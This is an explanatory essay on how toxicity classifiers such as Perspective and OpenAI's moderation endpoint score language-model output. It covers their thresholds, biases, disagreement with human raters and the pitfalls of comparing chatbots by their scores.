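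OpenAI's moderation endpoint checks text against 13 categories of content. For each category, it returns a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1. *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a post on a developers' forum, quotes OpenAI's documentation, which describes the score as the model's confidence that a text violates OpenAI's policy for that category. The documentation also says that the score should not be interpreted as a probability. A score of 0.9 therefore shows that the model is more confident than at 0.6, but it doesn't show how often texts with that score violate the policy.

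The endpoint also measures a different construct, policy violations rather than rudeness. Calm, friendly encouragement of self-harm could violate a policy, while a sarcastic remark about someone's cooking probably wouldn't. Researchers measuring hostile tone therefore can't treat the endpoint as a newer version of Perspective.

### Choosing a threshold

Many studies count the texts that score above a threshold, such as 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8, instead of using the scores directly. None of these thresholds is the point at which a text becomes toxic. RealToxicityPrompts uses 0.5, and Hartmann and colleagues give 0.7 as an example of a threshold that researchers often adopt without reporting it. Vidgen and colleagues describe 0.8 as Perspective's own recommendation.

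The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how common toxic texts are. Suppose a false alarm does harm a and a missed toxic text does harm b. If a text has probability p of being toxic, the expected harm is (1 − p)a from flagging it and pb from leaving it, so flagging is better when p is greater than a / (a + b). If missing a toxic response is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a moderator should flag every text with more than a 10% probability of being toxic. On a scale that is correct for a half-toxic collection, that probability corresponds to a score of 0.5 when 10% of texts are toxic, but about 0.92 when 1% are.

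Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a threshold. As *Model Quality* points out, a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate if 1% of comments are toxic. This is one reason Jigsaw preferred the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) warns that the choice of threshold "can drastically change results" when researchers test a classifier for bias against particular groups.

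The choice of threshold can also change the results of studies that use the classifier. Ivan Lewis, a candidate in the UK election, received about 3,700 tweets, of which ten scored above 0.7 but only two scored above 0.8. Vidgen and colleagues found that the threshold changed both how much abuse Lewis seemed to receive and when he seemed to receive it. The threshold had less effect on the timing for Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets. For her, a threshold of 0.8 showed much the same rises and falls in abuse as recalibrated probabilities did.

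The threshold matters even more when a study looks for the worst of many outputs. RealToxicityPrompts also reports the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5. Suppose a model's continuations are all harmless, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, independently. The chance of at least one false alarm among 25 is 1 − 0.99²⁵, so the model would appear to produce toxic text for about 22% of prompts. With a higher threshold that wrongly flags only 0.1% of continuations, the figure would be about 2.5%.

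Researchers who only need to know how common toxicity is can add up the probabilities instead of using a threshold. If 50 texts each have a 20% probability of being toxic, we should expect about 10 toxic texts, even though none would pass a threshold of 0.5. Vidgen and colleagues recommend this method, but only after recalibrating the scores. Perspective's raw scores for harmless texts are low but inflated, and there are so many of these texts that adding up their scores would make toxicity look much more common than it is.

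### When readers disagree

A threshold also hides disagreement between readers. In the competition that used the Civil Comments data, a test comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters said so. A comment that 5 out of 10 raters called toxic therefore got the same label as one that all 10 did, and 4 out of 10 was treated the same as none.

Labels near the cutoff also depend heavily on who rated the comment. If 60% of all potential raters would call the comment about the ridiculous idea toxic, a random group of ten has a 17% chance of including fewer than five who would, in which case the comment would be labeled not toxic. The fraction also varies between groups of raters, but a change from 0.5 to 0.4 describes the difference more fairly than a change from "toxic" to "not toxic".

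Some disagreement comes from unclear instructions. Welbl and colleagues noticed that their raters, who were judging text from language models, couldn't tell whether to count sarcasm, neutral reporting on war and crime, or quoting toxic text, even to disagree with it, as toxic. A rater could therefore reasonably give either answer for the refusal about Dana, though better instructions could settle such cases.

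Other disagreements reflect real differences between people. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, people who identify as LGBTQ+ and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. In the same study, tuning a classifier to individual readers improved its accuracy by 86% on average. If readers differ this much, no single score can predict all of their reactions well.

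Majority labels can hide the views of the people a comment is about. Suppose 10% of raters belong to the group a comment insults, and all of them find it toxic while nobody else notices the insult. The comment's label would be 0.1, well below any usual threshold, so a classifier that predicted the label perfectly would classify the comment as harmless.

Jigsaw later released the individual ratings for the Civil Comments data. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports Jigsaw's suggestion that weighting raters by their expertise or background could make models more accurate. Researchers who collect their own ratings can also report results separately for each group of readers. For example, "8% of all readers and 70% of disabled readers found this response demeaning" is more informative than a score of 0.08 or the label "not toxic".

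## Do toxicity scores agree with human readers of model text?

When human readers find a language model's writing less toxic, its average classifier score usually falls too. Scores for individual texts are much less reliable, especially when the model is rarely toxic.

### DeepMind's experiment

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues at the AI lab DeepMind ran a large test with human readers. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters, which is very small by today's standards. It continued whatever text it received and wasn't a chatbot.

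The researchers tried three ways of making the language model less toxic. First, they removed training documents that Perspective scored above a cutoff. The strictest cutoff, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. Second, they filtered the output by generating up to four continuations, stopping as soon as a second toxicity classifier scored one below 0.01, and otherwise keeping the one with the lowest score. Third, they steered the model by changing its internal activations as it generated text.

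The methods greatly reduced toxicity as measured by Perspective. The unmodified model wrote 25 continuations for each harmless prompt in RealToxicityPrompts, and for 44% of these prompts at least one continuation scored above 0.5. Combining all three methods reduced this to 1%.

To see whether people agreed with the scores, the researchers had at least three annotators rate each of 300 continuations from each version of the model. The annotators read the prompt and judged whether the continuation made it more toxic. High scores were rare, so the researchers included extra high-scoring texts and weighted the ratings to compensate. They discarded the "not sure" answers, about 1% of the total, and treated "toxic" and "very toxic" alike.

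Across the versions, the average human rating and the average Perspective score rose and fell together. A researcher who wanted to know which methods reduced toxicity would have got roughly the right answer from Perspective alone. For individual texts, the rank correlation between Perspective and the annotators was much weaker and varied a lot:

| Version of the model | Harmless prompts with at least one score above 0.5 | Correlation between Perspective and readers |
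|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 44% | 0.49 |
| Steering | 25% | 0.59 |
| Strictest training filter | 17% | 0.30 |
| Output filter | 5% | 0.35 |
| Both filters | 1% | 0.17 |
| Both filters and steering | 1% | 0.49 |

The filters probably reduced the correlation partly by removing high-scoring texts, which left less variation in toxicity. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was 0.49 again when the researchers added steering to both filters.

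Disagreement among the annotators explains only part of the gap. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.48. If we treat this as the reliability of a single annotator, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.73. A measure that perfectly predicted the average opinion of all possible readers would then correlate with the three annotators' average at about 0.86, well above any figure in the table.

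The annotators also had information that Perspective didn't. In an example from their instructions, the prompt is "Poor people don't deserve to live" and the continuation is "in nice houses". The continuation counts as toxic because it completes an insult, but a classifier that scores only those three words cannot detect the insult.

Some errors came from how RealToxicityPrompts cuts off text. The benchmark normally uses continuations of 20 tokens, which can end in the middle of a word. For example, "assume" may be cut to "ass", which the classifier may treat as an obscenity. For the human ratings, Welbl and colleagues used longer continuations that ended with a complete sentence, and found that scores and ratings tended to agree better on longer texts.

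### Why most high scores were wrong

The researchers looked separately at continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75. Readers found far fewer of these toxic than the scores predicted, and the gap grew as the methods became stronger. With the strongest methods, most of these texts were false positives. The evidence is thin for the version with all three methods, which had only three texts in the highest band of scores. But the pattern across versions is clear, and we'd expect it when toxicity becomes rare.

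Suppose a classifier gives a high score to 40% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 500 of a model's 10,000 texts are toxic, 295 texts get high scores, and 200 of those are toxic. If a new training method reduces the number of toxic texts to 25 of 10,000, about 110 get high scores, and 10 of those are toxic.

In this example, toxicity fell by 95%, but the share of texts with high scores fell by only 63%, from 2.95% to 1.1%. If the developers removed every remaining toxic text, that share would still be 1%. This is a floor effect, in which scores cluster at the bottom of the scale and no longer show real differences between models. Two models that both get high scores on about 1% of their texts could differ greatly in how often they are toxic.

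In DeepMind's experiment, the filters also removed some harmless text to which the classifiers tended to give high toxicity scores, which complicated the results. Welbl and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether lower scores would further reduce toxicity as people judge it.

### Toxic requests in chatbot conversations

Classifiers can also miss most of the toxicity in a collection. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 prompts that people had typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, for *TOXICCHAT*. Four researchers labelled about 7% of the prompts as toxic. In a trial on 720 prompts, their labels agreed 96% of the time. If this is the average for pairs of researchers, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.71, so their labelling was fairly consistent.

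The table gives results for several existing detectors and for two versions of RoBERTa, a small language model, that Lin and colleagues trained.

| Detector | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 84.3% | 11.7% |
| ToxDectRoBERTa | 75.9% | 22.4% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% |
| RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw's comments | 57.1% | 19.0% |
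| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% |

Perspective was nearly always right when it flagged a prompt, but it missed 97% of the toxic prompts. HateBERT detected most of them, but its precision was no better than that of random flagging.

Social media users mostly state their views, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. These requests can be polite but ask for something nasty, such as "Please write a cheerful song about why immigrants are lazy". Some users also tried to trick the chatbot into writing toxic text by using prompts that looked harmless, and Perspective flagged only 1.2% of these prompts.

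In the trial, Lin and colleagues found that prompts with higher detector scores were generally more likely to be toxic, although no threshold separated toxic and harmless prompts well. They trusted the scores enough to treat 4,668 prompts with very low Perspective scores as harmless without reading them. If a few of those were toxic, Perspective's true sensitivity was even lower.

ToxicChat's labels describe what users typed, not how the chatbot responded. If Vicuna politely refused to write the song, its response was harmless. The study shows that detectors trained on social media can fail badly on a new kind of text, but it doesn't measure how many toxic chatbot responses they would miss.

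### Names of groups

Toxicity classifiers often give high scores to harmless text that mentions a minority group. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw itself found in early tests that sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. People often mention such groups online to insult them, so a classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in five commercial services, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation endpoint. The study compared about 35,000 pairs of sentences that were identical except for words such as "gay" and "straight". On average, terms for gay people raised the score by 0.24, which is enough to push many harmless sentences over a threshold. But terms for Latino people often got lower scores than terms for white people. OpenAI's endpoint seemed the least biased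 of the five.

They also noticed a likely cause in HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech, where 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for these groups were labelled "hate". A classifier that relied only on the presence of one of these words would be right to score such a sentence 0.85 in this dataset, but that score would be badly wrong for a chatbot's explanation of the history of same-sex marriage.

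DeepMind's results show how this affects the evaluation of language models. Of the unmodified model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 4.1% contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all its continuations. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the high-scoring continuations contained the word. For "muslim", the share of high-scoring continuations rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

The 30.2% is a share of the high-scoring texts, and the filter greatly reduced their number, so the filtered model didn't necessarily write about gay people more often. If 1,000 texts had scored above 0.5 before filtering and 130 afterwards, "gay" would have appeared in about 40 of them each time. The share rose because the filter removed many of the other reasons for a high score, such as swearing.

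One of the researchers read 50 of these texts, chosen at random, and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. This was a rough check by one person, but it suggests that ignoring every flagged text that mentions a minority would also be a mistake.

This error is a particular problem for bias audits. If a model writes equally respectful paragraphs about gay and straight people, an audit may rate the paragraphs about gay people as more toxic because the classifier gives higher scores to text that names them. Auditors can check for this by swapping the group names in the model's responses and scoring them again. If the swap changes the scores by as much as the original gap between the groups, the gap comes from the classifier rather than the model.

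### Dialect

Classifiers often give higher toxicity scores to African-American English. Welbl and colleagues found that 27.9% of tweets in African-American English scored above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in "White-aligned" English, the English more typical of white users. This difference alone doesn't prove an error, because the researchers had no human labels for the tweets.

They did collect human ratings for a related experiment, in which the language model continued the tweets. The columns give the results by the dialect of the prompt:

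| | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model: prompts with at least one score above 0.5 | 72% | 59% |
| Unmodified model: average human toxicity rating | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered model: prompts with at least one score above 0.5 | 22% | 14% |
| Filtered model: average human toxicity rating | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective gives higher toxicity scores to the model's responses to African-American English, while human raters score its responses to both dialects similarly. Welbl and colleagues present this as evidence of the limits of automatic evaluation.

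The evidence is weaker than it looks because the classifier figures and the human ratings measure different things. The classifier figures, 72% and 59%, are the chances that at least one of 25 continuations scores high. If each continuation had the same independent chance of a high score, these would correspond to about 5.0% and 3.5% of single continuations, a difference of only 1.5 percentage points. The human ratings cover 100 texts per group, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.02 for the unmodified model, so they couldn't have detected such a small difference. The classifier may therefore have been right about it.

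Human readers can have the same bias as classifiers. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions didn't tell annotators which dialect a text was in, although earlier researchers had done this to reduce racial bias in the labels. Some annotators may not have known that people reclaim slurs about their own group and use them in a friendly way. The researchers were less concerned about this for model text because a language model has no such identity and they didn't think it was safe for one to use reclaimed slurs.

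Newer language models also have trouble with dialect when used to detect toxicity. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025) tested five on 60 language varieties and found that the models' judgments changed with the dialect.

### Repeating a slur to reject it

A response can contain hateful words without expressing hate, as in the refusal about Dana. The best evidence comes from Gligorić and colleagues' study of replies to hate speech and misinformation, where a reply repeated, on average, a run of three or four words from the message it answered. A classifier that relies on such phrases will find them in both the message and the reply.

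One classifier, a version of HateBERT trained on the ToxiGen dataset, flagged 24% of the replies that argued against hate speech and only 22% of the hateful messages. Perspective's identity attack score did better, flagging 21% of the replies and 67% of the hateful messages.

These percentages understate how much this matters for chatbots, because they often repeat a user's words. If someone asks whether a word is offensive, a good answer may have to include it. A model that explains its refusals will probably get higher toxicity scores than one that always says "I can't help with that", although many users would find the explanation more respectful.

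Describing unpleasant events causes similar errors, even when the text isn't hostile to anyone. A summary of a crime drama, for example, has to mention the crime. *Lost in Moderation* cites a study by Mahomed and colleagues of 3,309 plot summaries that GPT models wrote for 100 popular American TV shows. OpenAI's moderation system flagged a substantial share of the summaries, and the share varied by genre.

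### Hostility without hostile words

Classifiers also miss contempt that uses no insults. For example, "People like you usually find this difficult, so I'll keep it simple" contains only harmless words, but it might well offend a reader more than a swear word would.

The clearest figures come from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities. One statement claims that people's worth depends on how much melanin is in their skin. In the *Lost in Moderation* audit, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of ToxiGen's harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. It missed only 20.9% on Civil Comments, where abuse is usually explicit, but that result somewhat overstates its accuracy because Jigsaw trained it on comments from the same platform.

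The other services also missed many of the hateful statements in ToxiGen. Amazon's missed 51.9% and Microsoft's missed 63.9%. The audit reports a miss rate of 33.2% for OpenAI's endpoint, but this doesn't fit the endpoint's reported accuracy of 70.3% and false positive rate of 5.6%. On a collection that is half hateful, those two figures imply that it missed about 54%.

Perspective's AUC on the same statements was 0.83, so it usually scored hateful statements higher than harmless ones, but most hateful statements still fell below the threshold. A researcher who expects subtle hostility could use a lower threshold, though this would also flag more harmless statements.

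To see what had gone wrong, the auditors estimated how much each word contributed to a score. Pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" made hateful statements score as harmless. This is worrying for research on chatbots, which tend to write in a pleasant, encouraging style even when the content is condescending.

The auditors also read about 2,000 of the services' apparent mistakes. They judged 13% of Perspective's "false positives" to be hateful and 11% of its "false negatives" to be harmless. They were unsure about roughly another tenth. They agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of about 0.6). The published error rates therefore include some errors in the human labels.

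Word lists are even worse at detecting subtle hostility. For *RTP-LX*, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024) assembled toxic prompts in 28 languages, including some that native speakers wrote to be offensive without profanity. A list of toxic words and phrases flagged only 24% of the toxic prompts on average, ranging from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai. It flagged almost none of the harmless texts, so a match was good evidence of toxicity, but the absence of a match was very weak evidence that a text was harmless.

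They also had ten language models label the prompts. The models recognised violence, sexual content and insults fairly well, but often missed bias and microaggressions, which are small slights against members of a group. The human annotators agreed with one another about as well on these subtle categories as on the obvious ones, so the subtle categories were clear enough to label.

Classifier errors can reverse a comparison between chatbots. Suppose chatbot A openly insults users in 4% of its responses and chatbot B belittles them in courteous language in 8%. If a classifier detects 79% of the open insults and 25% of the courteous ones, and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it will flag about 4.1% of A's responses and 2.9% of B's. B will appear less toxic, although it is hostile twice as often.

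### When classifiers disagree

Researchers sometimes run several classifiers on the same responses, hoping agreement will show which scores to trust. Gugg and colleagues compared four safety classifiers in 2026 and found that agreement between them was mostly below a kappa of 0.20. Perspective and the ToxiGen classifier agreed most on responses to RealToxicityPrompts (0.331) and least on responses to ToxiGen's own prompts (0.08).

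The highest kappa in the study, 0.384, was between the two classifiers that check whether a model complies with harmful requests. Gugg and colleagues suspect that even the higher figures reflect similar training data or model designs rather than a real consensus about harm.

A low kappa between two classifiers doesn't show that either is wrong, since they may measure different constructs. *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, a paper from the research institute Ai2, reports that Perspective is very good at detecting explicit toxicity, while Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, can detect subtler dangers such as a link to an inappropriate website. The paper concludes that toxicity and safety are related but distinct.

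Kappa also has a lower maximum when two classifiers flag different numbers of texts. If one flags 6% of responses and the other flags 1.5%, their kappa can be at most 0.39, which it reaches when the first classifier flags everything the second does. Two classifiers that rank every response in the same order can still get this result if their thresholds differ.

Gugg and colleagues had no human labels for the responses, so their study can't show which classifier was right. The five models they tested are also old.

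When two classifiers disagree, human labels can show which one to prefer, at least for a particular collection of texts. Welbl and colleagues trained the classifier for their output filter on Jigsaw's public comments, so it had much in common with Perspective. Yet its scores correlated better with the annotators' ratings than Perspective's did in seven of the eight versions of the model that they compared. For the version with both filters, the correlation was 0.43 for their classifier and 0.17 for Perspective.

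### Tests on newer model responses

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It studied cases in which a user gives a model harmful text as part of a harmless task, such as proofreading a threatening letter. Two doctoral students labelled 600 responses, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint had a "consistency" of 0.81 with their labels, which the paper calls satisfactory.

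These responses are a hard test because the harmful words often come from the user. But the definition of harm probably made agreement easier. The texts involved severe content, such as targeted harassment and graphic violence, which the paper says shouldn't appear even in an explanation. A response that repeated such content could count as harmful whatever the model's attitude. If harm were defined by hostile tone instead, many of the same flags would be errors.

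How good 0.81 is also depends on what it measures. If it is the share of matching labels and half of the responses were harmful, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.62. If only 10% were harmful and the endpoint flagged 10%, 81% agreement would be slightly worse than chance. In tests by De Wynter and colleagues, Llama Guard matched the human labels more often than any other language model but ranked almost last on kappa.

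When toxicity is very rare, even good agreement with human readers may be little evidence that a classifier can detect it. In *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (2025), people and a language model rated machine-written conversations for toxicity on a scale where 5 meant "not toxic at all". The people's average was 4.70, and the model gave every conversation a 5. A correlation could not be calculated because the model's ratings didn't vary. Both sets of ratings indicated that the conversations were mostly harmless, but the model's scores didn't reflect the lower ratings that some people gave.

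A response can also get a good score because it is meaningless. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, edited the parameters of several language models to stop them from answering harmful requests. Some of the edited models responded by repeating a single word, as in "Car. Car. Car. Car", and a safety classifier counted such responses as safe. That label is correct because the text is harmless, but a study that reported only the safety score would not show that the model was broken. Dong and colleagues therefore added a separate program that detects extreme repetition.

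## When can scores be compared between models?

A difference between two models' scores reflects a real difference in tone only if the measure makes the same errors on both models' text. If the errors differ, which is called differential error, models with the same tone can get different scores, or a real difference can be hidden.

### How unequal errors create a difference

Some of the responses that a classifier flags really are hostile, and the rest are harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The share it flags is therefore

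observed rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Suppose that chatbots A and B are each hostile in 1% of their responses, and that the classifier detects 80% of the hostile responses from either. Its specificity is 98% on A's text and 96% on B's:

A: 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 2.8%

B: 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.99 = 4.8%

B appears about 70% more hostile than A, and the classifier's errors account for the entire difference.

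A classifier's specificity can easily differ this much between two models. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 2% of ordinary harmless responses but 22% of harmless responses that repeat a user's insult. The second rate is close to one in the study by Gligorić and colleagues, where Perspective wrongly flagged 20% of replies to hate speech. If A never repeats insults and B does so in a tenth of its harmless responses, the specificity is 98% for A and 96% for B.

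When hostility is this rare, sensitivity matters much less than specificity. If the classifier detected only 40% of B's hostile responses, B's observed rate would fall by 0.4 percentage points, whereas each percentage point of lost specificity would raise it by almost a full point. Someone comparing chatbots that are rarely hostile should therefore begin by reading the responses the classifier flagged.

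If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

If a classifier has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity for both models, a true difference of 5 points is measured as 3.9 points, and the models are still ranked correctly. Ratios are distorted more. If A is hostile in 1% of responses and B in 2%, the observed rates are 2.8% and 3.6%, so B appears to be hostile only 28% more often than A instead of twice as often.

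Researchers rarely check whether the errors are equal. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) did a small check of this kind on human and model text in *RealToxicityPrompts*. Their own judgments agreed with Perspective's ratings on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. That difference could be due to chance, but the correlation also fell from 0.83 to 0.65, which is harder to attribute to chance. The two sets of texts may have differed in length and in how much their toxicity varied, so we can't be sure that machine authorship was responsible.

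Small samples can't establish that error rates are equal. If readers confirmed that 200 responses from each chatbot in the example above were harmless, the standard error of the difference in specificity would be about 1.7 percentage points, so a real difference of 2 points could easily go unnoticed.

### How many responses per prompt?

Even a perfect classifier would give misleading comparisons if researchers sampled the models differently. Studies that use RealToxicityPrompts report expected maximum toxicity, which is the average of each prompt's highest score, and toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one toxic response out of 25. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) also uses the toxic fraction, which is the share of all responses that the classifier counts as toxic.

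The toxic fraction doesn't systematically change with the number of responses, but the other two quantities rise with it, as *Aya Model* (2024), which evaluates a multilingual model, points out. If every response has the same independent chance p of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag among k responses is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ:

| Chance per response | 1 response | 5 responses | 25 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
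| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 22% |
| 2% | 2% | 9.6% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 93% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99.6% |

The same model can therefore have a toxicity probability of 5% in one study and 22% in another. In the bottom two rows, one model gives toxic responses twice as often as the other, but with 25 responses both have a toxicity probability near 100%.

Expected maximum toxicity depends on sampling in the same way. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2, generating text without a prompt, had an expected maximum of 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100.

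Figures for the same model can look inconsistent for this reason. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 4.2% of GPT-2's responses scored above 0.5. Gehman and colleagues reported a toxicity probability of 48% for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts, but this is the chance of at least one toxic response in 25. By the formula, a 4.2% chance per response would give about 66% over 25 responses, so the older figure is lower than we'd expect.

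The two studies may have differed in other ways, but uneven risk across prompts would also produce a lower figure. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of a toxic response to every prompt, and another has a 10% chance on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest. Both have a toxic fraction of 1%, but over 25 responses their toxicity probabilities are 22% and 9% respectively. Risk does vary between real prompts. Gehman and colleagues found that for 1,225 of about 100,000 prompts, all five unmodified models they tested wrote at least one text that scored 0.9 or more.

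Unequal sampling can affect a comparison even within a single table. Gehman and colleagues compared several methods of making GPT-2 less toxic, partly by the probability of getting at least one toxic response to a prompt. On non-toxic prompts, this was 17% for a steering method called PPLM and 23% for further training on non-toxic text. But PPLM was so slow that they generated only 10 responses per prompt with it, instead of 25. If every prompt carried the same risk, 17% over 10 responses would correspond to 37% over 25. If the risk varied between prompts, the figure for 25 responses would be lower than 37%, so we can't tell which method was better.

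HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmark that publishes results for many models side by side, also uses these prompts and metrics. Pozzobon and colleagues list several differences from the original procedure:

| | RealToxicityPrompts | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | 25 | 5 |
| Choice of each next token | Random, among the likeliest tokens that together have 90% of the probability | Top-p and top-k both set to 1, which on some services means always taking the likeliest token |
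| Identical toxic responses | Each one counts | Count as one, but still out of five |
| Perspective score | For the whole text | For the first section that Perspective scores separately |

The factors in the second and third rows can also distort comparisons within HELM. If a company's service always picks the most likely token, its model will probably write the same response five times. Five identical toxic responses give a toxic fraction of 20%, whereas five different ones from another company's model give 100%. For toxicity probability, the five identical responses are in effect a single attempt, so the model has fewer chances to produce a toxic one.

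Papers sometimes use the same name for a metric but describe it differently. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) describes toxicity probability as an average toxicity score, expressed as a percentage. For Bloom 7B on non-toxic prompts, it reports a toxicity probability of 10.33% and an expected maximum of 0.09. An average score can't be higher than the average maximum, so the description must be wrong. The numbers are possible under the original definition, which is the share of prompts that produce at least one response scoring above 0.5. A reader who relied on the paper's description would misinterpret the table.

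### Length and format

Chatbots differ a lot in how much they write, and classifiers often process only the beginning of a text. Talas and Hutchings discovered in *Hacker's Paradise* that Perspective processed only the first 501 characters of the song lyrics they were scoring from a hacking forum. One post full of swearing scored 0.18 because it opened with a few harmless lines, and 0.63 without them. Any text placed after 501 blank spaces scored 0.14. According to its documentation, Perspective accepted texts of up to 20 kilobytes, and it returned no error message for these posts.

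Padding also lowered scores when it was shorter than the limit. A chatbot that opens with several sentences of sympathy may therefore score lower than one that doesn't, even if both then make the same rude remark.

BERT and many classifiers built on it can read only a limited amount of text, usually 512 tokens. This creates differential error when one model writes more than another. Suppose that model A writes 80 words per response and model B writes 400, and that 5% of each model's responses contain one rude sentence at a random point. A classifier that reads only the first 80 words and detects 80% of the rudeness it reads will find 80% of A's rude responses but only 16% of B's. Ignoring false alarms, it will flag 4% of A's responses and 0.8% of B's.

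Splitting B's responses into five pieces fixes this but causes another problem. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and a response counts as rude when any of its pieces is flagged, the false alarm rate will be 1% for A and 4.9% for B. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the share of pieces that the classifier flags, but that share measures how much of the text is rude, not how many users get a rude response.

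Longer text can score higher or lower. *GLM-130B* (2022), which introduces a Chinese and English language model, reports that Perspective's scores seemed to increase with sentence length, whereas Talas and Hutchings found that longer forum posts tended to score lower. The findings may be compatible, because most of the forum posts exceeded Perspective's length limit, while most of GLM-130B's responses, which had at most 128 tokens, probably fitted within it. A longer sentence has more room for an offensive word, which could raise its score.

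The GLM-130B researchers scored only the first complete sentence of each response, because models divide text into tokens differently and a 128-token limit therefore allows some models more words than others. This also avoids scoring words that are cut off at the end. But it ignores the rest of the response, and a chatbot's first sentence is often a pleasantry.

RealToxicityPrompts was designed for models that continue a text, but models trained as assistants may respond in other ways. Given half a sentence, a chatbot might write, "It looks like your message was cut off. What would you like help with?" This reply would get a very low toxicity score, but that score is little evidence of how toxic the chatbot's continuation would be. Zhang and colleagues found that Mistral 7B's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 21.7% before it was trained to follow instructions and 4.7% afterwards.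 Some of that drop could come from responses that aren't continuations.

A response can also be both toxic and a refusal. In one of their examples, a model completed a user's obscene insult and then added, "I can't engage with that kind of language." A study that counted refusals as harmless would overlook the insult, and a toxicity score alone would not show that the model had refused.

Formatting can affect the comparison when researchers score one sentence at a time, because a program that splits text at full stops may treat a ten-item list as a single sentence. A chatbot that often uses lists will then have fewer and longer "sentences" than one that writes paragraphs. To check whether quoted prompts explain a difference between two models, researchers can delete any passage that the response copies from the user and score the rest. If the difference disappears, the copied text caused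 it.

### Scores near the ends of the scale

When models are rarely toxic, almost all of their scores are close to zero. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) studied four open instruction-tuned models. Each generated one response per prompt from RealToxicityPrompts, and Detoxify scored the responses. In a pilot with one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, Zhou also added various amounts of random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt. The average toxicity scores were all between 0.0022 and 0.0028.

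Averages this low are hard to interpret. The average fell by 18%, but only from 0.0027 without noise to 0.0022 with a moderate amount. The highest-scoring tenth of the responses without noise accounted for three quarters of the overall average, yet this tenth averaged only about 0.02. Even the responses that determined the result were therefore probably mostly harmless.

Zhou mainly asked whether models with similar averages could differ in how extreme their worst outputs are. The tail index, ξ, describes how quickly extreme scores become rare. It is zero if they become rare exponentially, positive if they become rare more slowly, and negative if the scores have an upper limit. In the pilot, which used 2,000 prompts, the index was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with moderate noise, a difference of 0.28. When Zhou repeated the comparison with 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

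The pilot had too few extreme scores. Zhou estimated the index from the highest 5% of scores, which left 100 responses for each condition. The standard error of the difference between two such estimates is roughly

(1 + ξ) √(2/n)

where n is the number of extreme scores in each condition. With n = 100 and the pilot's values of ξ, this is about 0.26, so the apparent effect was barely larger than one standard error. A test of whether the statistical model fitted the data gave no warning, because a model can fit well and still have very uncertain parameters.

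Detoxify has a different problem at the top of its scale, where it gives very different texts scores just below the maximum of 1. Three responses by the model Mistral-Nemo scored between 0.995 and 0.998: one in which a character talks about committing a murder, a football fan's rant about a losing team, and a description of passengers swearing at a driver. Few readers would find these equally hostile. VADER's compound scores crowd together in the same way for long texts.

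The crowding also distorted the tail index. On the original scale, all four models seemed to have unusually many extreme scores, with indices between 0.9 and 1.2. Zhou converted each score s to ln(s / (1 − s)), which has no upper limit, and the indices dropped to between −0.18 and 0. This conversion spreads out the highest scores, but it can't separate a murder threat from a rant if Detoxify gives both the same probability that people would call them toxic.

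Even after the conversion, Zhou could have published a false result by trying only one cutoff for an "extreme" score. One of the five cutoffs Zhou tried gave a clear difference between Qwen and a Llama model, but Zhou rejected that result because Qwen's index changed too much at neighbouring cutoffs.

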